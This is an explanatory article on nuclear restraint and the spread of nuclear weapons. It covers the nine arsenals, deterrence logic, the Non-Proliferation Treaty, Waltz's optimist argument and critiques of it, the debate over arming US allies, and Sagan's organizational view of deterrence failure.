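# Nuclear restraint and the number of nuclear-armed states

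## What is nuclear restraint, and which states have the bomb?

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones, and a single large one can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used one in war since, although the number of states that own them has grown from one to nine. Scholars have disagreed since at least the early 1980s about whether this would continue if more states acquired them. Proliferation optimists expect the spread of nuclear weapons to make war between their owners less likely, while proliferation pessimists expect it to make nuclear use or accidents more likely.

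"Restraint" covers three kinds of behaviour that do not always occur together: not using nuclear weapons, not starting major wars against states that have them, and keeping nuclear forces at low readiness so that nobody can launch quickly.

Non-use is the form of nuclear restraint with the cleanest record. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for eighty-one years, though this doesn't count other actions, such as testing the weapons, threatening to use them and putting them on alert.

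The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, but nuclear weapons have not always prevented attacks elsewhere. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, though none of the three attackers had nuclear weapons. Nuclear states have also attacked each other. According to *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022), India became the first nuclear power to bomb the undisputed territory of another when it struck Pakistan in 2019.

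Nuclear-armed states differ most in how ready their warheads are for launch. *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert (Kristensen and Korda 2026). Nearly all of them are Russian or American, with a few French and British. China and India long kept their warheads apart from their missiles, which makes a hasty or mistaken launch much harder. Both may now be giving up this practice. The same survey estimates that perhaps 34 Chinese warheads and 12 Indian ones are with operational forces, but describes both figures as very uncertain.

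### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still use, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
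| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The date of a state's first test is only a rough guide to when it had a usable weapon. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and built deliverable bombs years later. Pakistan probably had a usable device about a decade before it tested one. Israel has never confirmed that it has an arsenal, and an essay on the history site Bunk dates its crossing of the nuclear threshold to 1967. Warhead counts are also uncertain, since analysts work from satellite images, official statements and estimates of how much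 plutonium and enriched uranium each state has made. North Korea, for instance, may have enough material for at least 90 warheads. The Russian and American figures used to rest partly on treaty declarations, but New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026.

The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. They also account for most of the fall in the world total, which stood above 70,000 in the mid-1980s according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The total is still falling only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026.

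Four other states once had nuclear weapons on their soil and gave them up. South Africa is the only country to have built its own arsenal and then scrapped it. It secretly made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed them in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The three states had sent all the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

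### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening punishment that would outweigh the attacker's gain. In autumn 2022, for example, American intelligence suggested that Vladimir Putin was considering a nuclear strike in Ukraine, and the US national security adviser publicly warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" (Stallard, 2026, *The new nuclear terror*).

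The logic fits in one line. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G*, would lose *C* if the victim retaliated, and puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. The threat deters if

*p* × *C* > *G*.

With nuclear weapons, the loss from retaliation, *C*, is so large that even a small probability of it, *p*, can deter an attack. If a government values a border province at 1 and its capital at 100, a 2 per cent chance of losing the capital is an expected loss of 2, which outweighs the gain from taking the province. That is why many people think nuclear deterrence is sturdier than conventional deterrence, where an attacker can hope to lose little. But the inequality applies only if leaders make this calculation and their forces obey them, so it doesn't cover an accidental launch or one by an officer acting without orders.

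It also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. A first strike here means a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. One missile carrying several separately aimed warheads could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Britain maintains this ability by keeping at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times.

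When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can attack the other without provoking retaliation that would destroy it. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. The Soviet Union and the United States reached this condition during the Cold War, when each had so many weapons in so many places that no surprise attack could have destroyed them all.

The stability–instability paradox is the idea that when mutual assured destruction rules out all-out nuclear war, smaller conflicts become safer to start. The usual example is from 1999, when Pakistan seized mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons.

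Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist whose 1958 paper Narang and Sagan take as their starting point, argued that a second-strike capability was hard to build and that the steps needed to protect it had drawbacks. Spreading weapons out, moving them around and keeping crews alert all make a surprise attack less tempting, but they also make an accident or an unauthorized launch somewhat more likely. A state that wants to discourage attack therefore has a reason to give up low readiness, and the goals of deterring attack and preventing accidents have conflicted ever since.

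### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the slow spread

The main legal barrier to new arsenals is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Other states that join promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a clause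 that has caused resentment for decades. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

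Most governments that have considered building nuclear weapons never did so. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that thirty-one countries had at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with deliverable weapons (the present nine and South Africa). Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, said in an interview for *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence* (Brailovska, 2026) that one new nuclear state appears every five to ten years. The pace has been slower lately, since North Korea, the newest nuclear state, held its first test twenty years ago.

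Pauly credits the treaty, the great powers that enforced it, sometimes selectively, and American extended deterrence. Extended deterrence is the pledge to defend allies with US nuclear weapons so that they need none of their own. The treaty's early history supports giving it only part of the credit. France and China stayed out at first, as did several states with active weapons programmes, and the essay on Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". Membership is also a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because a government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing.

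All three supports seem to have weakened. Pauly worries about allies such as South Korea as well as hostile states. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, which Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes mainly to the conflict over Iran. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran that February, for the second time in under a year. Iran has since shut out the inspectors who used to measure its stock of highly enriched uranium, about 1,000 pounds of which is close to weapons grade. Its politicians are openly debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran had not left by 23 November, when NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон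 о выходе из договора* (2026) reported an announcement by the head of the parliament's national security committee that deputies were ready to pass an exit law urgently.

### Four explanations of non-use

Narang and Sagan group the usual explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons into four: fear of retaliation, stakes too low to tempt any state to use them, a norm against use, and the small number of nuclear states. All four fit the past reasonably well, but this is weak evidence for any of them because there is only one outcome to explain. They lead to different predictions about what would happen if the number of nuclear states grew.

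If fear of retaliation explains nuclear restraint, the number of nuclear states should matter little. Two states that can each survive an attack and hit back, and that each accept this about the other, have no sane reason to use nuclear weapons against one another. A new nuclear state that builds such a force just adds another stalemate. This is the main optimist argument, which the American theorist Kenneth Waltz made famous. But Narang and Sagan doubt that any pair except the United States and Russia clearly meets its conditions. North Korea has about 60 warheads against an American stockpile of 3,700, and Washington has refused to accept that it must live with being vulnerable to North Korea's weapons. In a crisis, a government in North Korea's position may come to believe that it must use its weapons or lose them. On this theory, then, the effect of new nuclear states depends on the quality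 of their arsenals, and the outlook is bad if most are small and easy to find. Fear of retaliation also fails to explain why nuclear states have not used the bomb against enemies that lacked it. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using one.

Perhaps, instead, no nuclear state since 1945 has been desperate enough to use the bomb. On this account, leaders kept their crises small, partly because they feared where large ones might lead, and so nuclear use never looked worthwhile. More nuclear states in hostile neighbourhoods would then mean more chances for one of them to become that desperate. The closest recent case is Ukraine. Stallard reports that in autumn 2022 the Central Intelligence Agency put the chance of Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if the Russian rout continued. Russia then withdrew from the city of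 Kherson and used no nuclear weapons. The case is hard to interpret, because American warnings may have worked, the retreat may have been orderly enough to remove the temptation, or the estimate may have been too high. If low stakes explain the restraint, eighty-one years without nuclear use are little guide to what a nuclear state would do when facing defeat on its own territory.

The normative explanation for nuclear restraint is the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate, whatever the military advantage. Some scholars instead describe a tradition of non-use, which leaders maintain out of prudence rather than shame. On either account, whether restraint lasts depends more on which states acquire nuclear weapons than on how many do. A new nuclear state that shares the belief does not weaken the norm, but a state that relies on threatening to use nuclear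 weapons first, as Pakistan and North Korea do, has good reason to make such use sound thinkable, and more states in that position would weaken it.

Only the small-number explanation directly predicts that risk rises with the number of nuclear states. Each new one adds weapons to guard and a government that might misjudge a crisis, and newcomers with little money or experience may guard their weapons and handle crises badly. Narang and Sagan count "effectively" three nuclear states during the Cold War: the United States with its British and French allies, the Soviet Union, and China. Caitlin Talmadge, in a chapter of the same book, notes that six states actually had the bomb by the 1970s. She argues that the world still behaved as if it had two sides because the smaller nuclear powers leaned towards one superpower or the other. If she is right, the important number is how many nuclear states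 make their own decisions and have their own enemies, and that has grown faster than the total number of nuclear states.

Talmadge expects an increase in the number of nuclear-armed states to help deterrence in one way. A war involving more of them would be harder to predict and so more frightening to start, which should make deliberate attacks rarer. But such attacks are already rare, so she expects this benefit to be small and outweighed by other dangers. Governments would have more rivals whose vital interests they could misread, and there would be more arms races, which make accidents and unauthorized launches possible.

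## Why might deterrence work for every state that gets the bomb?

Talmadge expects deliberate attacks to become only slightly rarer as more states get nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known proliferation optimist, thought the effect would be large enough to outweigh the dangers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and thought there might someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. He preferred a slow spread to a fast one or none.

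Waltz found most forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons odd. No nuclear state had used the bomb against another, yet writers expected new nuclear states to do so. He asked instead how the weapons change a government's reasons for going to war. Their spread should bring more wars if they make conquest and blackmail easier, and fewer if they make it easier for states to protect what they have.

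### How high costs discourage war

Waltz argued that governments take less care when they expect a war to do them little harm. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected to beat Russia easily, and they blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information. He contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The leaders of both countries moved cautiously because they had little to gain and might lose everything.

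Nuclear weapons also make conquest less rewarding. The closer an attacker comes to taking something valuable, the more likely its victim is to retaliate. An attacker can therefore safely take only things too small to be worth the risk of a nuclear strike. States have often fought for territory to keep enemy armies far from their cities, but a state that relies on the threat of nuclear punishment has less need of such a buffer.

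Defenders usually care more about keeping their territory than attackers care about taking it, and both sides know this. Waltz thought this made the threats of weak nuclear states especially convincing, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that an enemy would readily believe they might use the bomb. But he limited the point to land whose ownership is clear. He did not expect an Israeli bomb to protect the territories Israel occupied, for example, so his theory leaves room for wars over places such as Kashmir.

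The rest of his case concerns miscalculation. Many wars begin because both sides think they can win, or at least avoid losing badly. In 1914 neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid war, although both believed their forces were about equal. Relative strength is hard to judge before a conventional war because it depends so much on allies, morale and new technology. It is easier for a government facing a nuclear enemy to estimate roughly how many of its cities it might lose. Its estimate can be far off without changing its decision, because losing two cities is about as good a reason to stay at peace as losing ten.

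New technology also matters less with nuclear weapons. Britain's *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another, but a better missile does not stop the enemy's old missiles from arriving. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence.

### Why a few warheads would be enough

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a successful attack and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. The threat deters when *p* × *C* > *G*, so the probability of retaliation has to exceed

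*p* = *G* / *C* = 10 / 1,000 = 1 per cent.

Waltz used the same reasoning to answer a common doubt about nuclear threats. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may bring more warheads down on its own, so it might hold back, and an attacker might count on this. Waltz replied that the attacker would have to be almost certain that no retaliation would come. With these figures, which are only an illustration, it would need to be at least 99 per cent sure.

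Waltz also argued that a small arsenal could deter an attack. In the 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such American estimates absurdly high. He suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies, and let its enemies suppose that it had more. Warheads are small enough to hide and move, and a truck or a small boat could deliver one. To destroy them all, an attacker would have to know how many there were, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire them in time. During the Cuban missile crisis, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

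If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten warheads, and the ten chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. That is nearly ten times the 1 per cent threshold in the example. To meet the threshold, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, however. If a single spy knew where all ten warheads were, or a single strike could kill everyone able to order their launch, then ten warheads would be little safer than one. Wohlstetter had worried about weaknesses of this kind, and he called the requirements for deterrence "stringent" in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Waltz set a much lower standard than Wohlstetter, because he asked what an attacker could not rule out rather than what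 a defender could count on.

Waltz also expected new nuclear states to avoid arms races. A force that only has to punish an attacker doesn't need to match the attacker's force, and most new nuclear states would be too poor to build more than they needed. He pointed to Britain, France and China, none of which seemed inclined to race. Britain and France have largely behaved as he expected, but China has not. *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025. It also cites the political scientist Peter Feaver, who found that no country has been content with a minimal deterrent for long. Apart from South Africa, no nuclear state has settled for around ten warheads, and even North Korea now has several times that many.

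Waltz could answer that governments often buy more weapons than they need, and he did allow for "human error and folly". But his theory is about what leaders believe, so if they don't feel safe with a small arsenal, they may behave less calmly in a crisis than he expected.

### Unstable governments, bitter neighbours and reckless rulers

Many people accept this reasoning for the United States or France but doubt that it would hold for a less stable government. Waltz thought such governments were unlikely to get the bomb, because a weapons programme takes years of steady administration and a leader who might soon lose power has more urgent concerns. If turmoil came after a state had armed itself, he could not see what a faction would gain from firing a nuclear weapon, or whom it would aim at. He accepted that one side in a civil war might use one against the other, but thought this would be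 a national tragedy that was unlikely to spread, because the great powers would have strong reasons to intervene.

This answers the fear that someone would fire the weapons deliberately, but does little to address who would be guarding them. In an early 2025 essay, the Federation of American Scientists recalled that the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991 left days of confusion over who controlled the Soviet arsenal, more than forty years after the Soviet Union became a nuclear state.

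Waltz worried less about hostile neighbours. The Soviet Union and China were hostile and shared a long border, and he thought nuclear weapons had made them deal cautiously with each other. He also saw little connection between how much two peoples hate each other and how much risk their governments will take. Israel and the Arab states had kept their wars limited despite plenty of hatred. The Soviet–Chinese example is mixed, though. Their troops fought on the border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but the fighting did not grow into a general war.

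Waltz thought deterrence would work even against rulers who seemed irrational, because it required very little rationality. He took up a phrase from Shai Feldman, who had argued that Arab leaders, like rulers everywhere, avoided excessive risks because they were "sensitive to costs". Waltz's examples were the two leaders whom people then most feared would get a bomb. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped taunting Britain when it looked as if British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya exchanged air raids with Egypt in 1977 but kept the fighting under control. Waltz argued that rulers want a country to rule. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he thought no Egyptian government would risk losing them, even to destroy Israel.

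Adolf Hitler is the hardest case. Waltz thought Hitler had calculated realistically between 1936 and 1939, and that a threat of massive destruction in Germany would almost certainly have stopped him. If it had not, his generals might have refused to obey. But Waltz admitted it was easy to imagine Hitler firing nuclear weapons in 1945, as enemy armies closed in. A ruler who is about to lose everything has little more to lose from retaliation. If *C* falls from 1,000 to 10 in the example, even certain retaliation only cancels out the gain.

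Waltz replied that a defeated ruler's orders may be ignored, as when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody carried it out. He also argued that other governments would take care never to push a nuclear state that far. He therefore expected small nuclear states to use the bomb only when their survival was at stake, and he called this responsible use. His second argument depends on other governments recognizing in time how desperate a ruler is. It also does not help when the main threat to a ruler is a revolt at home, which foreign governments may be unable to stop.

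Waltz was equally unworried about military control of the weapons. He argued that generals dislike uncertainty and that nothing is more uncertain than a nuclear battlefield. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, later based much of his reply to Waltz on the opposite view of military organizations.

### Two great powers and a slow spread

Waltz credited the peace since 1945 equally to nuclear weapons and to bipolarity, the division of the world between two great powers. When there are several great powers, alliances shift, and each government has to guess how strong an opposing coalition would be and whether it would hold together. The Soviet Union and the United States relied mostly on their own forces, which are easier to measure, and each could be certain who its main rival was.

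Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would not create more great powers. If peace depends on there being only two, adding more would be dangerous. But a state needs a huge economy and strong conventional forces as well as the bomb to be a great power. Several smaller nuclear states couldn't combine to form a great power either, because using nuclear weapons may be suicidal, and no government will let an ally make that decision for it.

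Waltz was right that the spread of nuclear weapons would not end bipolarity, but the collapse of the Soviet Union ended it ten years later. The great powers have still not fought one another directly, which suggests that nuclear weapons mattered more than bipolarity, the other cause Waltz gave for peace. The evidence is weak, though, because the United States had no rival of similar strength for most of that time. China is now becoming one. According to Montgomery and Yoshihara, the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Washington will then have to plan against large Russian and Chinese arsenals without knowing whether the two countries would act together. Waltz thought bipolarity had removed this kind of uncertainty.

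Kenneth Waltz was also optimistic only if the spread was slow. States need time to get used to nuclear weapons and to learn what they can't do with them, and he warned that rapid change could be destabilizing. So he opposed handing out bombs and wanted the United States to decide case by case whether to press a country to stop or quietly let it continue. The spread has been slow, with only two more nuclear states today than he counted in 1981, so his theory hasn't been tested in a period when several states arm at once.

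### When each side expects the other to back down

Waltz's calculation involves one defender and one attacker, who weighs a gain against a possible loss. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?* (The National Interest, 2002), a review of a later edition of the argument, the historian Marc Trachtenberg objected that wars often don't start this way. In 1939 Hitler was trying to make Britain back down over Poland, and Britain hoped he would back down instead. Neither wanted a war with the other that year, but they ended up in one because neither gave way.

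Nuclear weapons may make such a contest more dangerous if both sides believe in deterrence. Suppose a dispute is worth 10 to each of two governments, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If one thinks there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that the other will fight, it will stand firm, because its expected loss is 5 and its likely gain is 10. If the other makes the same estimate, it will stand firm too. Each then takes the risk because it expects the other to be cautious, and both estimates turn out to be wrong.

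Trachtenberg adopted the American strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking. When both sides have secure arsenals, they can no longer judge from the size of their forces who ought to yield. The government that seems more willing to risk a nuclear war gets its way, so governments have a reason to look reckless and to protect a reputation for toughness. Trachtenberg also doubted Waltz's belief that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would make everyone more cautious if deterrence failed. A government that had just lost a city might well retaliate in kind or go further.

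Trachtenberg's historical evidence is uneven. He pointed out that Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, whereas Waltz would have expected more caution. But the Communists also won the Chinese civil war that autumn, which gave Soviet leaders another reason for confidence. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence. American leaders chose a confrontation that they knew could lead to general war, and Trachtenberg thinks they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October if talks had failed, even though they believed some of the missiles there would be ready to fire. Waltz could fairly reply that both leaders drew back. Even so, Kennedy's government accepted a risk that looks far higher than 1 per cent, over missiles in a third country.

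Trachtenberg also had a different explanation for the calm of the later Cold War. Until about 1963 the United States could have struck first without suffering truly massive damage, so Moscow was under pressure to give way in a crisis. The two sides were more equal after that, but they had already reached political understandings, which he credited for the calm. If he is right, new nuclear rivals would need a political settlement of their own as well as secure arsenals.

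This objection would apply even if every state guarded its weapons perfectly. Sagan's criticism is about accidents and badly run organizations, and Trachtenberg noted that Sagan seems to concede that well-managed arsenals would keep the peace.

Another problem is that Waltz's own rule applies to the spread of nuclear weapons. He held that a small chance of ruin should outweigh a modest gain, and he trusted governments to see this. Letting more states acquire the bomb would probably mean fewer conventional wars, but it could also lead to a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Waltz answered that the great powers would stay out of other states' nuclear wars, so the damage would be local, and that the alternative for some countries was a ruinous conventional arms race. Those points are reasonable, but he put no numbers on the gain or the risk, and thirty-five years of peace among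 a handful of nuclear states could not have supplied them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker tried to settle the matter with a formal model a year later.

### Arming America's allies

The suggestion that more nuclear states might be useful predates Waltz. In July 1965, nine months after China's first nuclear test, *Nuclear Proliferation*, an article in Time, quoted Pierre Gallois, a retired French general and nuclear strategist. He argued that the United States could either help Asian countries build small arsenals or keep its own troops around China indefinitely.

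William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that this case rested on two premises that were "both implausible and inconsistent": that the United States could choose which countries got the bomb, and that it could stay out of their nuclear wars. Presumably he thought them inconsistent because a country that wants to decide who is armed has to remain deeply involved. He said that staying out would mean giving up American commitments all over the world. A presidential panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, had already concluded in its *Gilpatrick Committee Report* (1965) that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was clearly in the national interest.

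American governments mostly followed that advice, although they tacitly accepted Israel's arsenal. According to *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, the idea of arming allies returned to Washington in the 2010s. As a presidential candidate in 2016, Donald Trump suggested that Japanese and South Korean bombs might be inevitable and even beneficial.

Graefrath and Raymond (2025) made the fullest recent case in *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025. They urged Washington to help Canada, Germany and Japan acquire nuclear weapons because all three are stable and have professional armed forces under civilian control. They argued that a German arsenal would allow American forces to leave Europe, and that China might doubt the United States would risk a nuclear war over East Asia but would find a threat from nearby Japan easier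 to believe. They expected few other states to follow, since states usually arm in response to a neighbouring rival, as Pakistan did after India. They suggested that Washington could offer Poland a share in allied weapons instead.

Graefrath and Raymond accepted Waltz's account of how deterrence works but not his claim that the bomb makes almost any government careful. They would let only responsible governments acquire it. Yet they cited Kim Jong Un's caution with his arsenal as a reason to trust leaders in Ottawa, Berlin and Tokyo. If Kim's caution is good evidence, a leader's character matters less than they say. They also wanted Japan's weapons to protect other countries in East Asia. Waltz thought small arsenals were convincing because their owners used them to protect only themselves, so a promise by Japan to defend its neighbours would raise some of the same doubts as America's promise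 does now.

In *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (March 2026), Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, answered advocates of allies getting nuclear weapons by arguing that the United States would remain entangled in its allies' wars. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed islands, Japan would expect American help and China would plan to strike American forces in the region. Those forces could come under attack even if the United States said it wanted no part in the war.

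He also feared that nuclear weapons would embolden allies. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt to seize the Suez Canal against American wishes, and drew a Soviet nuclear threat. In 2024, by Dalton's account, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang, hoping to provoke an attack that would let him declare martial law. These cases show that allies can be reckless, but they don't show that nuclear weapons are the cause. Of the three countries that invaded Egypt, only Britain had nuclear weapons at the time, and South Korea has none. American economic pressure also forced the invaders out of Egypt, so Washington could still restrain a nuclear-armed ally in that case.

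Dalton's point about friendships that end is better supported. The United States overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan's programme later became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya, and some American officials now worry that its new long-range missiles are meant to deter the United States. The Soviet Union helped China towards the bomb, and the two countries were fighting on their border within a few years of China's first test. Friendly governments can also fall. The Federation of American Scientists recalled that Washington supported Iran's purchase of nuclear reactors in the 1970s, before the 1979 revolution. Less than a year after South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon, Graefrath and Raymond wrote that the country would be a safe custodian if it built a bomb.

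Like Foster, Dalton doubted that Washington could limit the spread of nuclear weapons to countries of its choice. A German bomb might lead Poland to want one, and China and Russia could arm friends of their own. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) also accused Graefrath and Raymond of underestimating how willing America's rivals would be to respond in kind.

Foster's other objection is somewhat weaker now. He assumed that his readers would find a retreat from America's commitments unacceptable, but many who now favour arming allies want at least a partial retreat and see allied bombs as a way to make it safe. Montgomery and Yoshihara argued that even these supporters would be disappointed. If the United States left Japan to arm alone, China might attack the programme before it produced a weapon. If the programme survived, Japan would enter what they call a "valley of vulnerability",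 with a few warheads against a much larger Chinese arsenal. If the United States instead protected Japan throughout and helped to build its force, the American burden would grow for years before it shrank, if it ever did.

How long a country stays vulnerable while building its arsenal depends on how many warheads it needs to deter an attack. Waltz thought that about ten well-hidden warheads might be enough, in which case Japan could get through this period quickly. Dalton thought it might take 100 or more that could survive an attack. He also thought allies would still have to pay for strong conventional forces, since nuclear threats do little to stop smaller attacks. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans in January 2026 that defending themselves without the United States would take 10 per cent of their national income instead of the 5 per cent they had promised.

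Allies may not wait for Washington to decide. In an article summarized in the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press warned in June that the American guarantee was losing credibility and that vulnerable countries might soon rush to build their own arsenals. Of the 42 American specialists CSIS interviewed, 21 opposed arming allies, but 19 said that attitudes had become more favourable over the past five or ten years or were heading that way. Specialists in nuclear weapons were the least supportive, while experts on grand strategy and particular regions were more open to the idea.

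## Why might military organizations make deterrence fail?

Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, argued that the biases and routines of armed forces could bring about a nuclear war their leaders did not want, unless civilians controlled them firmly. He made this case in *More Will Be Worse*, his main chapter in the book he wrote with Waltz. Sagan pointed out that officers, technicians and guards handle the weapons, and that they work in large organizations with their own habits and rivalries. He accepted that leaders want to avoid nuclear war, and his argument did not depend on any of them being mad or stupid.

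### How organizations depart from their leaders' aims

Waltz's calculation treats a state as one person weighing a gain against a loss. Sagan instead started from bounded rationality, the idea that people in organizations try to act sensibly but have limited time, information and attention. They look for problems where experience has taught them to look, and often accept the first solution that seems good enough. In the mid-1950s, for example, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. A surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed the aircraft on the ground, but SAC's planners had gained their experience in the Second World War, when nobody threatened the bases of their long-range bombers.

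Large organizations also depend on routines, which may continue after they become dangerous. In June 1967 Egyptian fighters flew defensive patrols around dawn and landed at 7:30. Israeli planners had noticed this and attacked at 7:45, when the aircraft were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast. Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel and lost nearly all of them within hours.

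Organizations sometimes pursue a narrow target and lose sight of their purpose, which organization theorists call goal displacement. Air force rules required the Strategic Air Command to crowd together the buildings at each base to save money on pipes, roads and utilities. This met the target for peacetime costs but made the bases easier to destroy.

Finally, the branches of an organization have conflicting interests. In the early 1950s American admirals feared that missiles would take money from their traditional programmes, and they wanted the Strategic Air Command to pay for any that went to sea. Even submarine officers were unenthusiastic, because they thought their job was to sink ships. Supporters of the Polaris submarine missile had to seek backing from a committee of civilian outsiders. Submarine missiles then became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

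### Three requirements for stable deterrence

Sagan took three requirements for stable deterrence from the optimists. One is that no state starts a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

| Requirement | Waltz's prediction | Sagan's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No preventive war while a rival is building its arsenal | An early attack is unlikely because the rival could rebuild, and a later one is too risky once the rival might have a few bombs | Officers will often favour an attack, and may get their way where civilian control is weak |
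| Forces that can survive a first strike | States will build them, because warheads are easy to hide and move | Armed forces left to themselves may neglect protection, and their routines may reveal hidden weapons |
| No accidental or unauthorized use | States will guard their weapons well, because a mistake could bring retaliation | Serious accidents are likely over time, even if everyone wants to prevent them |

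Most of Sagan's evidence is American, partly because more records are available on American nuclear operations than on those of any other country. He also considered the United States a hard test for his theory, because it has highly professional armed forces under strong civilian control. He argued that if the problems appear there, they are probably worse elsewhere.

### Why officers might favour preventive war

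Sagan gave five reasons why officers would look more favourably on preventive war than civilians do:

1. People who choose a military career tend to believe that war is coming sooner or later, and the career strengthens that belief.
2. Their training defines victory as defeating the enemy, so they give less weight to diplomatic, moral and domestic costs.
3. They prefer decisive offensives, which let them keep the initiative and follow their own plans.
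4. They plan one step at a time, and so think more about the coming war than about what would follow it.
5. They regard running the postwar world as the politicians' job.

American records from the early Cold War support much of this. In ordinary crises, officers were no more eager for nuclear war than civilians were. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb there. But they disagreed about preventive war. In April 1950 NSC-68, a government policy paper, rejected it, arguing that bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans and allies would find such a war repugnant. That September Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for recommending preventive war to the press. Sagan names six other air force generals who privately sympathized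 with the idea.

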